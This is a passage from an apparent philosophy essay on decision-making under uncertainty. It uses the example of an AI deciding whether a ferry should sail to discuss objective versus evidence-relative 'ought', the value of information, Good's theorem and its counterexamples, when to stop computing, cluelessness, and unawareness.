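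His main objection to objectivism is that it can't guide Jill. She knows that giving A is not what she objectively ought to do. If rational people intend to do what they believe they ought to do, an objectivist Jill would have to rule out A and gamble with John's life. Philip Fox argues more generally that a normative theory must be able to guide action correctly at least sometimes, and that objectivism never can.

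Graham gives a qualified defence of objectivism in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*. In one case, Chen flips a light switch to help Gomez find her wallet. All of Chen's evidence indicates that this will only turn on the light, but the switch is wired to a bomb, and twenty people die. Graham says an objectivist can call this wrong without blaming Chen, just as someone who mistakenly takes an identical coat from a cloakroom violates the owner's rights but isn't to blame.

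Graham also denies that objectivism is useless when people are uncertain. Suppose a selfish man becomes convinced that his well-being consists only of pleasure and the absence of pain. On this theory, his well-being doesn't depend on what he believes about it, but he can still use the theory under uncertainty by estimating how much pleasure each option might bring and how likely each result is. A conscientious doctor could do the same with an objective theory of right and wrong. She would give A because it is certain to be slightly wrong, whereas B and C each risk something far worse. This answers the complaint about guidance, but the doctor must do something she believes is wrong, which Kiesewetter considers irrational.

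Perspectivism has trouble with advice. Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This seems true, but Jill's evidence so far supports A. Kiesewetter answers that what she ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts, which will include what her colleague has told her. If the colleague is out of earshot, or Jill has good reason to distrust him, she ought to give A. Likewise, if a harbour authority had good reason to distrust an omniscient AI's advice, it ought to choose the safe option even though the advice was right.

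Zimmerman (2006) argues in *Is moral obligation objective or subjective?* that people are obliged to maximise expected value. He concedes that there may be no very helpful answer to someone who asks what they ought to do when they don't know what they ought to do. The dispute matters less to the decision itself than it seems to, since Graham's doctor and Kiesewetter's both give drug A. If objectivism is true, full knowledge may determine which act is right, as premise 7 says, but an AI without full knowledge still needs another way to choose.

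### What a report is worth

Suppose that suspending the ferry service costs 10, and that running it costs 40 if the steering has a fault and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of a fault is 0.2, running the service has an expected cost of 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than 10. So if the AI has to decide without any reports, it should let the ferry sail.

The value of information is how much an agent's expected result improves if it learns something before it acts. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar, 2026) gives the standard definition for perfect information. In terms of costs, it is the lowest expected cost of any single act, minus the expected cost if the agent learns the facts first and then picks the best act. If the AI knew whether the steering was faulty, its cost would be 10 with a fault and 0 without one, so its expected cost would be 0.2 × 10 = 2.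 Perfect information is therefore worth 8 − 2 = 6.

Running costs more than suspending whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 10/40, or 0.25. As before, the captain's report of a dead wheel raises it to 0.43, so the AI would suspend the service. A report of a working wheel lowers it to 0.03, so the AI would let the ferry sail. The expected cost with the captain's report is

0.42 × 10 + 0.2 × 0.1 × 40 = 4.2 + 0.8 = 5.

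The first term is the loss from suspending the service after the captain reports a dead wheel, which he does with probability 0.42. The second is the loss from running with a fault he missed, which happens with one fault in ten.

The passenger may then report a bang from below deck. If the captain has reported a dead wheel, the probability of a fault becomes 0.69 with a bang and 0.27 without one. Both are above 0.25, so the AI suspends the service either way. If he has reported a working wheel, the probability becomes 0.10 or 0.02, so the ferry sails either way. The passenger's report changes the AI's beliefs but not its order, so it doesn't lower the expected cost:

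| What the AI learns before it decides | Expected cost | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 0 |
| The passenger's report only | 6 | 2 |
| The captain's report only | 5 | 3 |
| Both reports | 5 | 3 |
| Whether there is a fault | 2 | 6 |

This result depends on the costs. If suspending the service cost 12, the AI would suspend it only if the probability of a fault exceeded 0.3. It would then let the ferry sail if the reports were of a dead wheel and no bang, and having both the passenger's report and the captain's would be worth about 0.3 more than having the captain's alone.

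Information can also be worth more in combination. The encrypted rudder log and the factors of the recorder's number are useless without each other, but together they might reveal whether the rudder failed, and knowing that is worth up to 6.

Simulating every possible report doesn't replace hearing a real one, because it leaves the probability of a fault at 0.2 and the expected cost at 8. But it lets the AI calculate the figures in the table before it asks anyone, and so see that it should call the captain first and needn't wake the passenger afterwards.

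The AI can also send an engineer to open the steering compartment. Suppose this would delay the first sailing and cost 2. An omniscient AI would never order the inspection, since it would already know the result. For an AI with no reports, inspecting and then choosing the better order costs 4 on average, 2 for the inspection and 2 for the order, compared with 8 for letting the ferry sail at once. Asking the captain first, and sending the engineer only if the captain reports a dead wheel, lowers the expected cost to about 3.4.

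### Good's theorem

The passenger's report adds nothing to the captain's, but it does no harm. I.J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free evidence never makes an agent's expected result worse. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering A.J. Ayer's question of why probabilities based on more evidence are better guides to action. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in a note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and Torsell shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931.

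The proof relies on the fact that an agent with more evidence can always ignore it. Let c(a, s) be the cost of act a in state s, and let P(s, k) be the probability that the state is s and the evidence turns out to be k. Without the evidence, the agent has to pick a single act, and its expected cost is

the minimum over acts a of Σₖ Σₛ P(s, k) c(a, s).

With the evidence, it can pick a different act for each k, and its expected cost is

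Σₖ of the minimum over acts a of Σₛ P(s, k) c(a, s).

The second figure can't be higher than the first, because the agent could pick the same act for every k. The two are equal if one act is best whatever the evidence turns out to be.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) proves the theorem by treating the value of a decision as a function of the agent's probabilities, which can be drawn as a graph. If q is the probability of a fault, the AI's expected cost is 40q up to q = 0.25 and 10 above that, so the graph rises and then goes flat. A report moves q up or down but leaves the average of q unchanged, so it lowers the average cost only if the possible new values of q lie on opposite sides of the bend. The captain's report moves q from 0.2 to either 0.43 or 0.03, which are on opposite sides. The passenger's report then leaves q on the same side, so it doesn't lower the average cost any further.

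Free evidence can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. With probability 0.24, the steering is sound but the captain reports a dead wheel, so the AI suspends the service and wastes 10. With probability 0.18, there is a fault and he reports it, which saves 30. On average, his reports save 5.4 and waste 2.4, a net gain of 3, which is the value in the table.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several conditions for the theorem, including that the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states and that the agent will later update and choose as it now expects to. Other people's reactions matter too. If the AI's questions to the captain start a rumour that the steering has failed, and people crowd onto an older, less safe boat, the AI might have done better not to ask.

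Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives a simple case in which learning changes the value of an act. Someone wants to read a crime novel for the suspense, and a free plot summary would spoil it. In another case, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she thinks you will choose if you have no evidence about them, so you can expect to get the dollar. Someone then offers you a note that is 90% likely to name the right box. If you read it, you will follow it and expect only 90 cents. Schwarz's analysis assumes causal decision theory.

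The theorem also assumes that agents can tell what evidence they have received. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered from 0 to 59. A person who glances at it can judge the direction only to within one step. If the hand points to 53, she learns only that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so her evidence favours "even" although the truth is odd. Her evidence favours the wrong answer in this way wherever the hand points. If bets on "odd" and "even" each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar if correct, she will buy the losing bet whenever she looks and neither bet if she doesn't.

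She could avoid this by working out that only a hand at 53 would have left her with those three possibilities. Ahmed and Salow assume she can't, because she doesn't know exactly what her evidence is. They acknowledge that this assumption is disputed, but say that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on whether it's true. The problem seems less serious for an AI, which can usually store an exact record of its inputs.

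### When to stop thinking

Good's theorem is about evidence that takes no time or resources to obtain, but thinking takes time, and the ferry is due to leave at six. In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks. The benefit is the expected improvement in the agent's choice, and the drawback is mostly delay. The agent should perform the computation with the highest net value, and act once no computation has a positive net value.

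Suppose the captain has reported a working wheel, so the ferry is about to sail at an expected cost of 1.4. The AI could spend another hour simulating how the steering gear wears. It thinks there is a 1% chance that this will raise the probability of a fault to 0.5, and that otherwise the result won't change its decision to let the ferry sail. At that probability, sailing would have an expected cost of 20, and suspending the service would save 10. The extra hour is therefore worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. If the expected cost of the delay is higher, the AI should let the ferry sail now.

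Estimating what a computation is worth also takes time, so the AI could spend the whole night deciding what to think about. Russell and Wefald used simple estimates, for example by assuming that the agent would act right after the next computation. But this assumption can undervalue computations that help only in combination. Finding the factors of the recorder's number doesn't change the AI's order until it has also decoded the log, so a rule that looks one step ahead might give no value to searching for them.

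MacFie concentrates on the simpler approach of fixing a limit on computing resources and choosing the best method within it. He assumes that the person analysing the methods has no such limit, because modelling the analyst's limits too would lead to a regress. An engineer could do this analysis before the AI went into service, but the AI can't do it afresh for every emergency.

The rule also explains why simulating more viewpoints soon stops being worthwhile. Five independent witnesses, each as reliable as the captain, would lower the expected loss from 8 to about 2.7, but five who repeated the captain would lower it only to 5. Simulated witnesses are often closer to the second group, because a model's mistake about ferry captains affects every captain it simulates.

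Suppose each of n simulations gives an estimate whose error has variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't. If ρ is 0.2, a million simulations are no better than five independent estimates. Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins were too much like one another, so present models are likely to have this problem. Phoning one real witness may improve the estimate more than running another thousand simulations.

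### Effects too distant to predict

The figures of 10 and 40 cover only the effects that the harbour authority thought to count. The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that an act's unforeseeable effects are usually far larger than its foreseeable ones. If the AI delays the ferry, some couples will go to bed at a different time and conceive different children, who will have descendants for thousands of years. One of those descendants may start or prevent a war. Lenman concluded that if the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, people have hardly any idea which acts are right.

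The usual reply is that these effects cancel out in expectation. The AI has no more reason to expect a future tyrant from a delay than from an on-time departure, so it can ignore both possibilities. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves accepted this reply for simple cases like these, but argued that it doesn't work when there are specific reasons on both sides. A suspension might make the authority more careful about safety for decades. It might also cause families to leave the island, its school to close, and more people to travel on dangerous roads. These effects don't mirror each other, so the AI can't assume that they cancel out, and it has no good way to weigh them.

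Simulation could help with effects like these over the first few years, but the errors in a simulation of a whole society would probably grow. The AI would also need viewpoints that never become actual. Hájek, in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, points out that only the act someone performs has actual consequences, so comparing acts requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Even a complete record of every viewpoint from now to the end of time would leave out what would have happened if the AI had given the other order.

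Jackson suggests that agents can reasonably concentrate on effects they can predict. He argued that people may favour their friends and family partly because they can better predict what will help those close to them. The AI can likewise give more attention to tomorrow's passengers than to people in a thousand years, without thinking the passengers matter more. This is a good reason to study nearby effects first, but it doesn't show that the distant effects are equally good whichever order the AI gives.

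### Possibilities nobody has listed

Greaves's problem involves possibilities that people can describe. An agent may also fail to conceive of a possibility, which is called unawareness. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that decision theory usually assumes the decision maker can list every possible state of the world. The AI lists two states, one with a steering fault and one without. If a loose cable lies across the channel and nobody has thought of it, the AI can't give it a probability or calculate the value of looking for it.

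When the AI thinks of the cable, it adds a possibility to its list rather than learning that one already there is true. Some theorists hold that a new possibility should lower the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so that if the current was four times as probable as the steering before, it still is. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson reject this as a general rule. While thinking about cables, the AI might notice that one could also jam the rudder without the captain knowing, and so become more suspicious of the steering.

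Rathke's theorem allows an agent to suspect that its list is incomplete, and one response is to keep a reserve for the unforeseen. In *Unintended Consequences* (2026), an agent gives each act a probability of producing a surprise and revises these probabilities with experience. The agent also estimates how good or bad a surprise would be, although it can't describe one. If the AI added 3 for unforeseen trouble to the cost of running the ferry and nothing to the cost of suspending it, running would cost 11 and the AI would keep the ferry in port. Adding 3 to both wouldn't change its order. The AI therefore needs to know which order is more likely to produce a bad surprise.

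Past records can help set the reserve. If the authority has suspended the service a hundred times without unexpected harm, the reserve for doing so again should be small. But records are little help with new kinds of act or with surprises that take centuries to appear. Critics can also say that a number for something nobody can describe is too easy to adjust until it supports the order the AI already preferred.

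Another response is to replace the single probability with a range. Suppose the evidence supports any probability of a fault between 0.1 and 0.4. Running then has an expected cost between 4 and 16, while suspending still costs 10. A cautious rule is to choose the act whose worst expected cost is lowest, which here means suspending the service. Iskandar recommends also calculating the value of information for every probability in the range. Perfect information about the steering is worth 3 at a probability of 0.1, rising to 7.5 at 0.25 and falling to 6 at 0.4. An inspection that costs 2 is therefore worthwhile at every probability in the range.

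However, using ranges of probabilities can make free evidence harmful. Suppose the probability of a fault is exactly 0.2, and a warning lamp in the wheelhouse is wired either to light up when there is a fault or to light up when there isn't. The AI has no idea which, so it allows any probability from 0 to 1 for each wiring. Whether it then sees the lamp lit or unlit, a fault could have any probability from 0 to 1. Under the cautious rule, the AI lets the ferry sail if it doesn't look at the lamp, at an expected cost of 8, but suspends the service if it does look, at a cost of 10. It could avoid this by deciding in advance to ignore the lamp, but only if it could keep to that decision.

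Critics also object that the ends of a range are as hard to justify as a single number, and that wide ranges often don't help people decide. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that unawareness makes the second problem severe for people who care impartially about all of an act's consequences. He thinks their estimates of an act's total effects should be so imprecise that they may have no reason to prefer one act to another. Someone who insists on a best guess can always choose, but an arbitrary guess makes the choice arbitrary too. DiGiovanni's conclusion doesn't apply to an authority whose job is to get people across the harbour safely, because the authority doesn't have to add up every effect its decisions will ever have.

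The AI could also prefer acts it can reverse. If it holds the ferry for two hours, it can still let it sail at eight, and the engineer may find the loose cable while looking for the pin. The delay can help even if the AI never thought of the cable. But the AI may not know which acts are reversible, since that depends on their effects. If Lenman is right about distant effects, no act is fully reversible, because even a short delay can change who is born. Waiting can also close off an option. If the passenger's hospital appointment is at seven, a ferry that leaves at eight won't get her there in time.
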